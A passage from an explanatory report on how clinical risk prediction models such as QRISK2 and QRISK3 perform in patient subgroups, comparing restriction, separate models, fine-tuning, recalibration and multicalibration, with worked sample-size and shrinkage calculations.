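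Collins and colleagues, in their guide to evaluating prediction models, say publication bias is almost certainly a concern because journals have little interest in publishing validation studies, especially unexciting ones. They also suspect that developers are less likely to publish poor results for their own models. When developers keep a model's equation secret, independent researchers can't test it, so the developers' results may be the only ones available. Collins and colleagues want researchers to look for groups in which a model predicts less accurately and to report those groups alongside the model's successes.

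Selective reporting can also make a model look worse than it is. A critic who tests many subgroups and publishes only the worst results may persuade a committee to exclude patients for whom the model works well. Publishing results for every subgroup named in the protocol guards against selective reporting in either direction.

### The restriction on QRISK2 in diabetes

In February 2014, NICE published draft guidance that recommended QRISK2 for assessing cardiovascular risk, except in people with chronic kidney disease or diabetes. *Validation of QRISK2 (2014) in patients with diabetes* (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle, 2014) explains that NICE made the exception for diabetes because researchers had tested QRISK2 in populations that included people with diabetes, but not in those people alone. The diabetes exception was therefore a response to missing evidence, since nobody had shown that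 the model failed in this group.

For type 2 diabetes, the draft recommended the UKPDS Risk Engine, a model built specifically for that disease. For type 1, it recommended no risk assessment. (Type 1 diabetes usually begins earlier in life, when the body stops making insulin. Type 2 is far more common and usually develops in later adulthood.)

The developers of QRISK2 responded by testing it separately in the two groups:

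| | Type 1 diabetes | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,588 | 26,759 |
| Cardiovascular events | 465 | 5,771 |
| Mean age | 37 | 61 |
| C-statistic, women (95% interval) | 0.822 (0.788–0.856) | 0.703 (0.691–0.715) |
| C-statistic, men (95% interval) | 0.841 (0.812–0.872) | 0.696 (0.685–0.706) |

Hippisley-Cox and colleagues concluded that the model was well calibrated in both groups, based on graphs of predicted and observed risk across tenths of patients. They also trained a separate model for people with diabetes, adding a measure of blood sugar control and disease duration, but it did not perform significantly better.

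The report gives clear patient and event counts and precise C-statistics, but it has no E/O ratios or calibration slopes and does not break down the results by age. The missing age breakdown matters most for type 1 diabetes, because only 124 of those patients were 65 or older. The high C-statistics therefore provide almost no evidence of how QRISK2 performs in older people with the disease.

The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. They disclosed in their report that Hippisley-Cox was a director of a company that produces software for clinical risk models, and that Coupland was a consultant to it. The test patients came from the same database as the training patients, although the researchers say a second database gave similar results.

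Still, their criticism of the proposed replacement was strong. The UKPDS model was trained on about 4,500 newly diagnosed patients aged 25 to 65 who had been referred to hospital clinics between 1977 and 1991. The draft guidance cited four tests of the model, each with between 272 and 798 patients, and C-statistics ranged from 0.63 to 0.74. Calibration was poor in two tests, good in one and unreported in the fourth.

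UKPDS also gave separate risks for coronary heart disease and stroke, and NICE proposed adding them. The model's website advised against this, and the sum counts some people twice because the same person can have both. None of the four studies had tested the sum. The restriction would have replaced a model that had not been tested in these patients' subgroup with an untested method.

The final guideline, published in July 2014, recommended QRISK2 for people aged up to 84, including those with type 2 diabetes, according to Diabetes on the Net's *The new NICE lipid modification guidelines and their implications for diabetes care* (2014). The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the validation contributed to the reversal. Either way, the restriction did some good because it prompted the developers to produce the missing evidence.

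### What NICE advises now

NICE now recommends QRISK3 for people with type 2 diabetes aged 25 to 84. It advises against using any risk tool for people with type 1 diabetes, people with reduced kidney function or protein in the urine, and people with inherited disorders of blood fats, such as familial hypercholesterolaemia. Doctors should consider everyone in these groups to be at high risk.

This seems odd at first, because QRISK2 ranked people with type 1 diabetes much better than those with type 2. The committee's reason was that nobody had tested QRISK3 in people with type 1 diabetes or kidney disease outside the population used to develop it. It was less strict about type 2 diabetes, choosing QRISK3 over QRISK2 because QRISK3 performed better in the population as a whole.

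For other groups, NICE keeps the model but warns that the available tools may underestimate their risk. Its list includes people receiving treatment for HIV, people who have recently stopped smoking and people with autoimmune disorders. The committee drew up the list from clinical experience, and it doesn't include the size of the errors. A doctor whose patient is being treated for HIV and has a predicted risk of 7% cannot tell whether the true risk is nearer 8% or 14%. The guideline allows doctors to prescribe a statin below the 10% threshold if they judge that the patient may be at high risk.

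The warning about severe mental illness is more informative because it gives a cause. QRISK3 puts moderate to severe depression in the same category as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, but the committee believed that depression raises cardiovascular risk less. The model's weight for the category may therefore be too low for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The committee still recommended using QRISK3 for them, with clinical judgement.

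The list covers only underestimation and omits QRISK3's overestimation of risk in older people and those with several illnesses. The committee considered it particularly important not to label people as low-risk by mistake. That is a reasonable priority when the treatment is a statin, but an 80-year-old who is unsure about taking another tablet gets no warning that the predicted risk may be too high.

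### Will anyone act on the warning?

A computer system can calculate a risk score automatically from a patient's records, while a warning in a guideline works only if the doctor remembers it. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues made a similar point in 2014, noting that general practice software already included QRISK2, but doctors would have had to enter data separately for UKPDS, which takes time and can lead to mistakes.

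The move from QRISK2 to QRISK3 created the same difficulty. QRISK2 omits several risk factors, including migraine, steroid tablets and severe mental illness, so NICE told doctors to use QRISK3 for patients with any of them, even if their software still ran the older model. Pulse Today, a news outlet for general practitioners, reported that some doctors would have to type these patients' details into the online calculator. NICE's *Update information* (2023), the guideline's change log, states that NICE removed its reference to that calculator in October 2025 because healthcare professionals should not use it for direct patient care. After that, any practice whose software still lacked QRISK3 had no simple way to follow the advice.

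Even NICE's main recommendation on statins has had a limited effect. NICE cites national audit data showing that about half of people with a QRISK score of 10% or more take a lipid-lowering drug. It does not know how many of the others were never offered one and how many declined or stopped treatment. A warning about one subgroup in a long guideline is unlikely to have more influence than the 10% threshold.

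Building the restriction into the software would be more reliable. If a calculator gives no score to a patient outside the intended population, or shows the warning next to the score, the doctor does not have to remember the restriction. But someone still has to decide what the doctor should do instead of relying on the score.

### What takes the model's place?

A model that performs poorly in a subgroup may still be better than no model. If a hospital withdraws it without replacing it, doctors will estimate the risk themselves, and their estimates could be less accurate and vary more between doctors. Researchers seldom know whether this would happen, because validation studies usually test the model's predictions but not the doctors' own.

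NICE avoids part of this problem by giving doctors defaults for some groups. People with type 1 diabetes or kidney disease count as high-risk without a calculation. Doctors should also assume that people aged 85 or over, whom QRISK3 does not cover, are at increased risk because of age alone. These rules are easy to follow, and anyone with suitable data can test them as they would test a model.

The 2014 validation data allow a rough check of the rule for type 1 diabetes. The patients had 11.5 cardiovascular events per 1,000 person-years, which would amount to a ten-year risk of about 11% if the rate stayed constant. This is above the 10% treatment threshold, so calling the whole group high-risk is defensible on average. But nearly half the patients were under 35, and many of them probably had a risk well below the average. QRISK2 could have helped to identify them, since its C-statistics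 were above 0.8.

Treating every patient as high-risk has less of a drawback in type 2 diabetes. QRISK2 estimated a ten-year risk of 10% or more for 83% of these patients, so doing so would have changed the advice for only about one in six.

When a model's use is restricted in a subgroup, clinicians lose any useful information it still provides there. If the model ranks patients well but underestimates their risk, withdrawing it discards a useful ranking. Little is lost if the model can barely rank patients and almost everyone is above the treatment threshold, as with QRISK3 in women aged 75 to 84, because a simple rule gives nearly the same advice.

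## Does a separate model for the subgroup do better, or does it overfit?

Unlike a warning, a separate model changes the predicted risks for the subgroup. Researchers train it only on the subgroup's patients, so it can give blood pressure a smaller weight in patients over 75 if the data support that. But the separate model usually has as many weights as the original, and researchers have to estimate them from far fewer patients when the subgroup makes up, for example, 4% of the cohort.

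Pooled models have done better in most published comparisons. Separate models have done better in some datasets, mainly where the pooled model was too simple to represent how the groups differed.

### How much overfitting to expect

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, use a formula by van Houwelingen and le Cessie to estimate overfitting. It gives the heuristic shrinkage factor:

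S = (χ² − p)/χ²

Here p is the number of weights the researchers consider, and χ² (the likelihood ratio statistic) measures how much better the model fits its training data than a model that gives everyone the average risk. A predictor unrelated to the outcome still raises χ² by about 1, because it fits chance patterns. So about p of χ² is noise, and S is the share that is real. S also estimates the model's calibration slope in new patients.

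Suppose a pooled model has 20 weights and a χ² of 500 in 10,000 patients. S is 480/500, or 0.96, so overfitting is slight. A separate model for a subgroup of 400 looks very different:

1. If each patient carries as much information as in the full cohort, the real part of χ² is 4% of 480, or about 19.
2. The noise is still about 20, because there are still 20 weights.
3. χ² is therefore about 39, and S is 19/39, or 0.49.

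The fitted effects would be about twice as strong as they should be. If a patient's predicted odds were four times the subgroup's average, the true odds would be about twice the average.

To reach an S of 0.90 with 20 weights, the part of χ² that reflects real signal must be 180, which takes 3,750 patients, or 37.5% of the cohort. With 400 patients, the researchers could estimate about two weights at the same S, provided those two predictors carried all of the information. If a narrow case mix halved the information per patient, a model with 20 weights fitted to 400 patients would have an S of 0.32.

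Researchers can multiply all the fitted weights by the shrinkage factor S and re-estimate the intercept. Riley and colleagues give an example from van Diepen and colleagues, who trained a model on 394 patients with diabetes starting dialysis, 84 of whom died within a year. The bootstrap estimate of S was 0.903, so they reduced the weight for each year of age from 0.047 to 0.042 and the other weights in proportion.

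Applying a shrinkage factor corrects the spread of the predictions but leaves the patients in the same order, so it can't repair poor ranking. The factor is also an estimate, and Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020) warn in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that it is often imprecise in small samples. The estimated correction also tends to be too mild when a model looks excellent by luck, which is when correction is most needed.

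### When wrong weights beat noisy ones

A separate model may overfit and still predict better than the pooled model, because the pooled model's weights may be wrong for the subgroup. Suppose 20% of the 400 patients have the event, and the pooled model has the blood pressure error from the earlier example, adding 0.30 to LP per 10 mmHg instead of 0.15, but its other weights are right.

If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, the typical error in the pooled LP is 0.15 × 2 = 0.30, and its square is 0.09. The separate model has no such bias, but chance affects all 20 of its weights. Its average squared error is roughly

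p/(nφ(1 − φ)) = 20/(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.31

where n is the number of training patients and φ is the event rate. The pooled model is closer to the truth, although one of its weights is double what it should be. If LP is normally distributed and the predictors are unrelated to one another, the C-statistic in the subgroup would be about 0.65 with the correct weights, 0.64 with the pooled model and 0.61 with the separate one.

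The two errors are equal at about 1,390 patients, or at fewer if more of the pooled weights are wrong. If four weights were wrong by this amount, the pooled model's total error would be 0.36, and the separate model would already do better with 400 patients.

Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir (2024) show the same conflict in *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups*, using simulated data with a continuous outcome. They generated a large group of 300 people and a small one of 100, with 30 predictors, ten of which affected the outcome. Three of those ten had a weight of 3 in the small group and 1 in the large one. Separate models predicted well in the large group but poorly in the small one, which had too little data. A pooled model that gave the small group its own intercept also did poorly there, because it used the same weights for those three predictors in both groups.

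Adding people to the large group made the pooled model worse for the small group, whose share of the data shrank. When Smolyak and colleagues reduced the random variation in the small group's outcomes, 100 people were enough to build a good separate model, but clinical outcomes such as death are seldom that predictable.

### How many patients training needs

For a yes-or-no outcome, the 2020 guidance by Riley and colleagues sets four minimum requirements for a training sample. Researchers calculate the number of patients for each and use the largest:

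- an estimate of the overall risk to within 5 percentage points
- an average error of no more than 5 percentage points in individual predicted risks
- an expected shrinkage factor of at least 0.9
- a difference of no more than 0.05 between the model's apparent fit and its fit after correction for optimism

The shrinkage requirement is often the most demanding. Its formula is

n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

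where R² is the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors explain. With 20 weights, an R² of 0.1 and a target of 0.9, n is 1,698. The invented cohort has an R² of about 0.047, for which the formula gives almost the same answer as before, roughly 3,740 patients. If the subgroup is 4% of the population, researchers would have to collect data on about 94,000 people to train a separate model that meets this requirement.

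An older rule of thumb is ten events per weight, but Riley and colleagues found that a model that diagnoses Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, needed at least 4.8, and one that predicts a second blood clot needed at least 23. The invented subgroup has 80 events, or four per weight, and would need about 37 per weight.

What counts in these calculations is the number of weights the researchers tried, including those they dropped. A 2026 study of older patients with lung cancer shows how easily this goes wrong. *Peripheral blood T-lymphocyte subsets provide prediction of early postoperative recurrence* started with 23 candidate predictors, 670 patients and 136 recurrences. The researchers used the data to choose five predictors, then checked the sample size as if there had only ever been five. For five predictors and their expected R² of 0.15, the shrinkage formula asks for 275 patients.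 For 23 it asks for about 1,260, nearly twice as many as they had. (They used the lasso, a method that shrinks weights and drops some predictors, but Riley and colleagues caution that such methods do not guarantee a solution to overfitting.)

Training samples are often too small even before the data are split into subgroups. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* cites a review in which 67% of studies were at high risk of bias because their samples were too small. According to Riley and colleagues, machine learning may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression to keep overfitting small.

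Even when a study meets the minimum sample size, its risk estimates for individual patients may still be considerably uncertain. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2024) make this point in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* and offer a way to calculate how large a sample would make individual estimates acceptably precise. Estimates from the pooled model can be uncertain too. *Effective sample size* (2023) proposes telling patients how many people like them a prediction is effectively based on, for example 55. That number can be very small for unusual patients, even when the model was trained on 23,000 people. Pooling helps these patients only to the extent that other patients' data are relevant to them.

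### A large comparison in hospital records

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison between training one model on all patients and training a separate model for each subgroup, in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used records of 212,140 Stanford inpatients to predict, at admission, death in hospital, a stay of seven days or more, and readmission within 30 days. They also predicted deaths in two intensive care databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 patients) and eICU (30,680). They defined the subgroups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, one characteristic at a time.

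Their baseline was a neural network trained in the ordinary way on everyone. They compared it with four alternatives:

- **Separate models.** Each subgroup had its own model with its own settings. Here they also tried logistic regression, in case a simpler model suited the smaller samples.
- **Balanced sampling.** Neural networks learn from small batches of patients, and each batch contained equal numbers from every subgroup.
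- **Worst-group selection.** They chose when to stop training, and which settings to keep, by the performance of the worst-off subgroup instead of the average.
- **Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).** Training itself aimed to improve the worst-off subgroup.

Ordinary training minimises the average log loss over all patients. DRO instead solves

minimise over θ: maximum over λ of Σ λₖℓₖ

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓₖ is the average loss in subgroup k, and the λₖ are subgroup weights that add up to 1. The maximum puts all the weight on the subgroup with the highest loss. In practice, the algorithm moves there gradually by repeating two steps:

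1. Multiply each λₖ by exp(ηℓₖ), where η controls the speed, and rescale so that they add up to 1.
2. Adjust θ a little to reduce the weighted loss.

Suppose two subgroups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.2. With η = 1, the weights become 0.475 and 0.525 after one round. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the weights would become 0.27 and 0.73.

The log loss rises with the event rate, so a subgroup can have a high loss even when the model fits it well. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. Predicting the age group's average risk for every patient would give a loss of 0.04 in the younger group and 0.17 in the older one. Plain DRO would therefore concentrate on the oldest patients however well the model fitted them. Pfohl and colleagues also tried a version that subtracts this baseline loss, one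 that sets the subgroup weights by AUC, and two that adjust for subgroup size.

For deaths in hospital, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.827 overall and 0.73 at ages 75 to 89. None of the alternatives raised the AUC in that oldest group. The exceptions in which an alternative did better on some measure were few:

| Alternative | Improvement over pooled training |
|---|---|
| Separate models | Calibration error 0.30 percentage points lower at ages 18–29 and 0.27 lower at 30–44 |
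| Balanced sampling | Calibration error 0.35 points lower in Black patients |
| Selection by worst-group AUC | AUC about 0.007 higher overall and in women, and 0.013 higher in the "other" ethnic group, but worse calibration overall |
| DRO | Calibration error 0.37 points lower at ages 75–89 |

The calibration error is the average gap between a patient's predicted risk and the risk on the calibration curve. At ages 18 to 29, the pooled model's error was 0.63 percentage points. Only 0.69% of these patients died, so the average error was almost as large as the average risk. Training a separate model for this age group roughly halved the error. Both age groups that benefited from separate training were large, with 24,638 and 47,177 patients, and recalibration might have corrected much of the error with far less data.

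In the other four prediction tasks, pooled training was best overall and in each subgroup, again with few exceptions. Some of these exceptions are probably due to chance, because Pfohl and colleagues compared several methods on three measures in 13 Stanford subgroups.

The pooled network was probably hard to beat because its inputs included age, sex and ethnicity. Such a network can learn that a predictor matters less at 80 than at 40, so training separate models probably added little. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that large datasets and flexible models may have masked benefits that would appear with simpler models, smaller cohorts or extreme imbalance between groups. They did not test combinations such as patients over 75 with heart disease. To improve a subgroup's predictions beyond what pooled training achieves, they recommend collecting more data from that subgroup or taking measurements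 that make its outcomes less noisy.

### Where separate models won, and where they did harm

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested simpler models on smaller datasets, and their results are more favourable to separate training. They divided each of six datasets into four or six groups, by age and sex in five and by age and HIV status in the sixth, and compared logistic regressions on held-out patients. One pooled model included terms for the group characteristics but gave every other predictor the same weight in all groups.

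| Dataset | Patients | AUC, pooled with group terms | AUC, separate models | Change in AUC, worst and best group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | 0.870 | 0.817 | −0.190 to +0.039 |
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | 0.750 | 0.803 | −0.005 to +0.119 |
| Cardiac patients, eICU | 1,341 | 0.768 | 0.762 | −0.104 to +0.096 |
| Cardiac patients, MIMIC | 5,289 | 0.854 | 0.870 | +0.006 to +0.053 |
| Intensive care, by HIV status | 7,797 | 0.890 | 0.888 | −0.246 to +0.017 |
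| Deaths, MIMIC | 25,366 | 0.848 | 0.880 | +0.011 to +0.114 |

The last column compares separate models with a generic model that isn't given group membership. In the largest dataset, every group did better with separate training. A logistic regression uses the same weights at every age unless it includes interaction terms with age, so separate training gave these models a flexibility that Pfohl and colleagues' networks already had.

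The size of the dataset is a poor guide to whether separate models will do better. The dataset in the fifth row has 7,797 patients, but the AUC in one group fell by 0.246 with separate training, presumably because few of the patients had HIV. Separate training can also improve ranking but worsen calibration. In the largest dataset, the average calibration error was 2.5% with separate models and 2.0% with the pooled model, and in one group the error was 2.5 percentage points higher with the separate model than with the generic one.

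Adding terms for group membership to a pooled model can make its predictions worse for some groups. In the sleep apnoea data, terms for age and sex reduced the overall training error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% in women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% in men under 30. Suriyakumar and colleagues report that such effects also appeared in the test data.

They explain the harm with an invented example of 101 patients. All the young men and old women have the disease, and none of the young women or old men do. A generic model that classifies everyone as healthy makes 50 errors. A model with one term for youth and one for being female can identify both groups with the disease, but it also flags every young woman, because she has both characteristics. It makes 24 errors, all of them in young women, for whom the generic model was always right.

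Suriyakumar and colleagues propose that each group should do at least as well with its own predictions as with the generic model's, and at least as well as with those intended for any other group. Training one extra model is enough to check the first condition. If a group does worse with its own predictions than with the generic model's, the simplest remedy is to give it the generic model's predictions.

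They applied this check to a model of death in 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding terms for sex and race increased the error rate by 2.7 percentage points in Black men. In Black women, the resulting model had an AUC of 0.443, worse than chance, while a separate model reached about 0.76. This large gain from separate training is uncertain because the test set contained only about 400 patients across six groups. Choosing the best model for each group by its test results would also exaggerate the gains.

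A model trained for a single disease may not do better either, as the QRISK2 developers found with their separate diabetes model. The groups that differ most from other patients may also be too small to train on. *Contrasting Global and Patient‐Specific Regression Models via a Neural Network Representation* found that one model was adequate for most patients, and the first subgroup it identified as deviating had only 30 people.

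### Fine-tuning a general model

Fine-tuning takes a model trained on all patients and continues training it on the subgroup alone, so the subgroup's data are needed only to adjust the existing weights.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled ECG Screening for LVSD in LBBB*, compared fine-tuning with separate training in people with left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical wiring that changes the shape of an electrocardiogram (ECG). The models used the ECG to detect a weak left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Only about 1.8% of the 364,845 recordings used to train the general model showed the block. All four models had the same design, and Lee and colleagues tested them on the same 1,334 recordings from another hospital:

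| Training data | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 364,845 recordings | 0.899 | 0.883–0.915 |
| All recordings, then fine-tuning on one hospital's block recordings | 0.903 | 0.887–0.918 |
| 6,471 block recordings from four hospitals, found by software | 0.879 | 0.862–0.896 |
| 6,558 block recordings from one hospital, checked by experts | 0.841 | 0.820–0.863 |

Both separate models did significantly worse than the general one, and fine-tuning made no significant difference (p = 0.43). The two separate models had almost equal amounts of data, but the one with unchecked labels did better. Its recordings came from four hospitals, and that variety may have helped more than careful labelling.

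Fine-tuning changed which patients the model flagged. At the chosen thresholds, the general model had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 41%, while the fine-tuned model had 72% and 90%. The AUCs were nearly equal, so most of this difference comes from the choice of thresholds. Raising the general model's threshold for these patients would have given a similar balance of sensitivity and specificity without retraining.

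The general model is the researchers' own approved product, and several of them work for the company Medical AI. The 1,334 recordings came from only 468 patients, so the p-values are probably too small. Still, the gap of 0.058 between the general model and the expert-checked one is too large to dismiss on those grounds. The result is from one condition and one kind of test, and may not carry over to models that use ordinary health records. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets before fine-tuning might also help small groups in those models.

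### A fair test

Testing a separate model on the same patients who revealed a failure cannot show that the model fixes it. In the earlier example of a search through 1,000 groups of 100 patients, the worst group had an observed risk of 33% by chance. The pooled model correctly predicts 20%, so its E/O ratio in that group is 0.61. A separate model trained on the same 100 patients predicts 33% on average and has a ratio of 1.00, so it appears to fix the failure. In new patients from this group, the pooled model's ratio would be 1.00 and the separate model's would be 1.65.

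With new patients, or with a subgroup that researchers named before seeing any results, nested cross-validation makes good use of limited data:

1. Divide all patients, inside and outside the subgroup, into ten parts. Set one part aside.
2. Train the pooled model on the other nine parts, and the separate model on the subgroup's patients in those nine. Choose predictors and settings by a second cross-validation within the nine parts.
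3. Score both models on the subgroup's patients in the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the difference between the models.

The inner cross-validation matters because trying 30 settings and reporting the best one's score is another way to overfit. The pooled model must go through the same procedure. It has an unfair advantage if its training data include the test patients. Using an old pooled model from another hospital unfairly favors the separate model. Both models also need the same candidate predictors. Otherwise, a separate model for patients with diabetes that includes blood sugar control may perform better because of that measurement, not because it was trained separately. The comparison should also include a recalibrated pooled model, which may achieve the same gain with much less data.

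Scoring both models on the same patients makes the comparison more precise, because an unusual patient tends to affect both scores, but the margin of error is still wide in a small subgroup. In the invented group of 400 patients with 80 events, each C-statistic would have a standard error of about 0.036. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the 95% margin for their difference would be about ±0.045, which is larger than the 0.03 gap between the pooled and separate models. Adu Bonsu found in simulations that the usual formulas are unreliable in very small subgroups and give confidence intervals that are too narrow. He recommends larger validation cohorts, shrinkage or bootstrap methods instead.

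Researchers can combine models patient by patient instead of choosing one for the whole subgroup. Zhang and colleagues grow many trees on bootstrap samples to estimate how well each model predicts for different kinds of patient. For each new patient, they weight each model by the share of trees in which it predicts best for similar patients. If the separate model is best in 30 of 100 trees, it contributes 30% of the prediction. The trees need data that neither model was trained on, and a small subgroup may have too few patients to set some aside.

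When the comparison is inconclusive, the choice depends on which model must be shown to be better. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to see a significant gain before using group membership at all. The same standard suits separate models, because using an overfitted one can do much more harm than keeping a pooled model that is nearly right. The standard is hard to meet when the gain is small, because confirming a gain half as large takes about four times as many patients.

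## How can the full model be revised to serve the subgroup?

Revising the full model is a compromise between leaving it unchanged and training a separate one for the subgroup. Researchers keep the weights estimated from all patients and re-estimate only what seems wrong for the subgroup. This can mean changing one number or rebuilding the equation, and the risk of overfitting grows as they estimate more numbers from the subgroup's data.

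A revision is worthwhile if it removes more error than it adds. By the formula used for separate models, each quantity estimated from 400 patients, 30% of whom have the event, adds about 1/84, or 0.012, to the average squared error in LP. A new intercept adds 0.012, a new intercept and slope add 0.024, and 20 new weights add 0.24.

### Recalibrating the intercept and slope

The smallest revision adds a constant to LP for everyone in the subgroup. For the earlier group of 400 patients, with a predicted risk of 20% and an observed risk of 30%, the constant is

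ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.20/0.80) = 0.54

Its standard error is 1/√84, or 0.11, so the 95% interval is about ±0.21, from 0.33 to 0.75. A predicted risk of 9% rises to 14.5%, with a range of 12% to 17% across the interval. That whole range is above a treatment threshold of 10%, so the doctor's advice would change in the same way throughout.

The correction removes a squared error of 0.54², or 0.29, and adds 0.012. In a group of 40 patients with the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.14 to 1.22, so the data could not establish that the model underestimates risk.

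Recalibrating the slope as well means fitting

log-odds of the event = a + b × LP

to the subgroup's patients, where b pulls predictions together or spreads them out. The standard error of b is roughly 0.11 divided by the standard deviation of LP. If that deviation is 1, the slope has a margin of ±0.21. If it is 0.41, as in the earlier example of a narrow case mix, the margin is ±0.52, so an estimated slope of 0.6 would be compatible with a true slope of 1. The slope is therefore hardest to estimate in groups whose members resemble each other, such as people in a single age band.

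Re-estimating only the baseline made a breast cancer model's calibration more consistent across countries. Riley and colleagues describe a test by Snell and colleagues, who used patient data from eight countries to check the model's predictions of death over time. The 95% prediction interval for the calibration slope in a new country was 0.41 to 1.58. When Snell and colleagues re-estimated the baseline death rate in each country and left every predictor's weight unchanged, the interval narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08, and the share of variation between countries that chance could not explain fell from 98% to 35%.

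In a logistic model, a new intercept would leave the slope unchanged, so the slope here presumably compares predicted risks with observed ones. The method may also look somewhat better than it is if the same patients were used both to re-estimate the baseline and to test it. Even so, an improvement of this size suggests that most of the problem was the baseline risk and that the weights were largely sound.

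Recalibrating a model with two numbers can correct the average and spread of its predictions, but not more complicated errors. *Evaluation of Diabetes Risk Models Applied to the Prediction of Incident Dysglycaemia*, published in 2026, recalibrated four models in African migrants, middle-aged people in Soweto and a Swedish population. The E/O ratios and slopes all moved close to 1, but in the Swedish cohort the average gap between predicted and observed risk was still 0.5 percentage points for the best model and 2.3 for the worst. The model that performed best in the Swedish cohort and among the migrants performed worst in Soweto.

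Corrections may also work less well in other cohorts. In *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* (2026), recalibrating the Pooled Cohort Equations improved calibration for both sexes and all ethnic groups in one Singapore cohort. In a second cohort, the recalibrated equations still outperformed the originals, but errors remained for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women. *Risk-based referral model to nephrologist specialist care in Stockholm* (2025) describes a kidney failure equation that still underestimated five-year risk after it was recalibrated for Sweden.

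*Predicting Textbook Oncological Outcomes with Machine Learning* notes that recalibration with a positive slope doesn't change how patients are ranked within the subgroup. It can, however, improve how they are ranked relative to patients outside it. In the earlier example of four patients, the model gave a subgroup member who had a heart attack a lower risk (6%) than a patient outside the subgroup who did not (8%). Doubling the odds for both subgroup members raises their risks from 6% and 4% to 11.3% and 7.7%, and the C-statistic for all four patients rises from 0.75 to 1.

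### Whose intercept, and why is it wrong?

Some researchers recalibrate once for the whole population to avoid overfitting. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* (2026) applied a falls prediction model to 32,410 users of mental health and learning disability services, fitted one intercept and one slope, and used them in every subgroup. This approach is safe and keeps the subgroup results comparable, but it cannot fix an error that affects only some subgroups.

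In *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026), a small stroke study, a model predicted death in hospital from age, sex, stroke severity and a blood marker of inflammation, with no term for population group. It predicted 41 deaths in total, and 41 occurred. But it predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, where 31 occurred, and 15.6 among Arab patients, where 10 occurred. The slopes showed no sign of differing between the groups (p = 0.751), while the intercepts differed (p = 0.048). Separate intercepts would be the natural revision, but each group's own interval is compatible with correct predictions, and a new intercept for the Arab patients would depend on ten deaths.

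Even a well-estimated correction can be the wrong one. *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises adjusting a model without considering what caused the miscalibration. One of its examples is the Framingham model, which overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers replaced the model's average risk factor values and event rate with those of each new population but did not discuss why these groups differed. Others did the same for Indigenous Australians, whose risk the model underestimated.

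The cause matters because the observed events are not always the right target, as in the earlier examples of missing fracture records and widespread statin use. And if the group's event rate was unusual for a few years, the new intercept will soon be out of date.

### Correcting many overlapping groups at once

An 80-year-old woman with kidney disease belongs to at least three groups: women, people over 75 and people with kidney disease. If each group has its own correction, the corrections can conflict. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) proposed multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list, however much the groups overlap.

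Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, describe a version that works on the predictions of any finished model:

1. List the groups. Divide predicted risks into bands, such as 0% to 10%. Choose a tolerance α for the calibration error and a minimum size γ.
2. For every combination of group and band larger than γ, compare the average predicted risk with the observed frequency.
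3. If the gap in a combination exceeds α, shift the predictions of its patients to reduce the gap.
4. Check all combinations again, since a shift can move patients into another band and change the averages of other groups.
5. Stop when no gap exceeds α. For a new patient, apply the same shifts in the same order.

A simplified example, without bands, shows why the list matters. A model gives everyone a risk of 10%. There are 100 patients over 75 with kidney disease, 300 who are only over 75 and 300 who only have kidney disease, and the tolerance is one percentage point. Patients over 75 have an observed risk of 18%, so the first shift adds 8 points to their predictions. The average prediction in kidney patients is now 12% against an observed 18%, so the second adds 6 points there. That pushes the average for patients over 75 up to 19.5%, and a third shift takes 1.5 points off. Both groups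 are then within the tolerance, but their overlap is not:

| Patients | True risk | Prediction, two groups listed | Prediction, overlap also listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 with kidney disease | 30% | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| Over 75 only | 14% | 16.5% | 14.6% |
| Kidney disease only | 14% | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee covers only groups that the chosen search method can identify. If the model fails in a group that the method can't identify, its performance there may stay the same or get worse.

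Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, tested an adapted version on the Pooled Cohort Equations, in 1,021,041 patients, and on FRAX, a fracture risk model, in 1,116,324. The subgroups were combinations of age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both models were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many subgroups. After the correction, the variance of the ratio between observed and predicted events across subgroups fell by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX, equivalent to falls of about 89% and 76% in the standard deviation.

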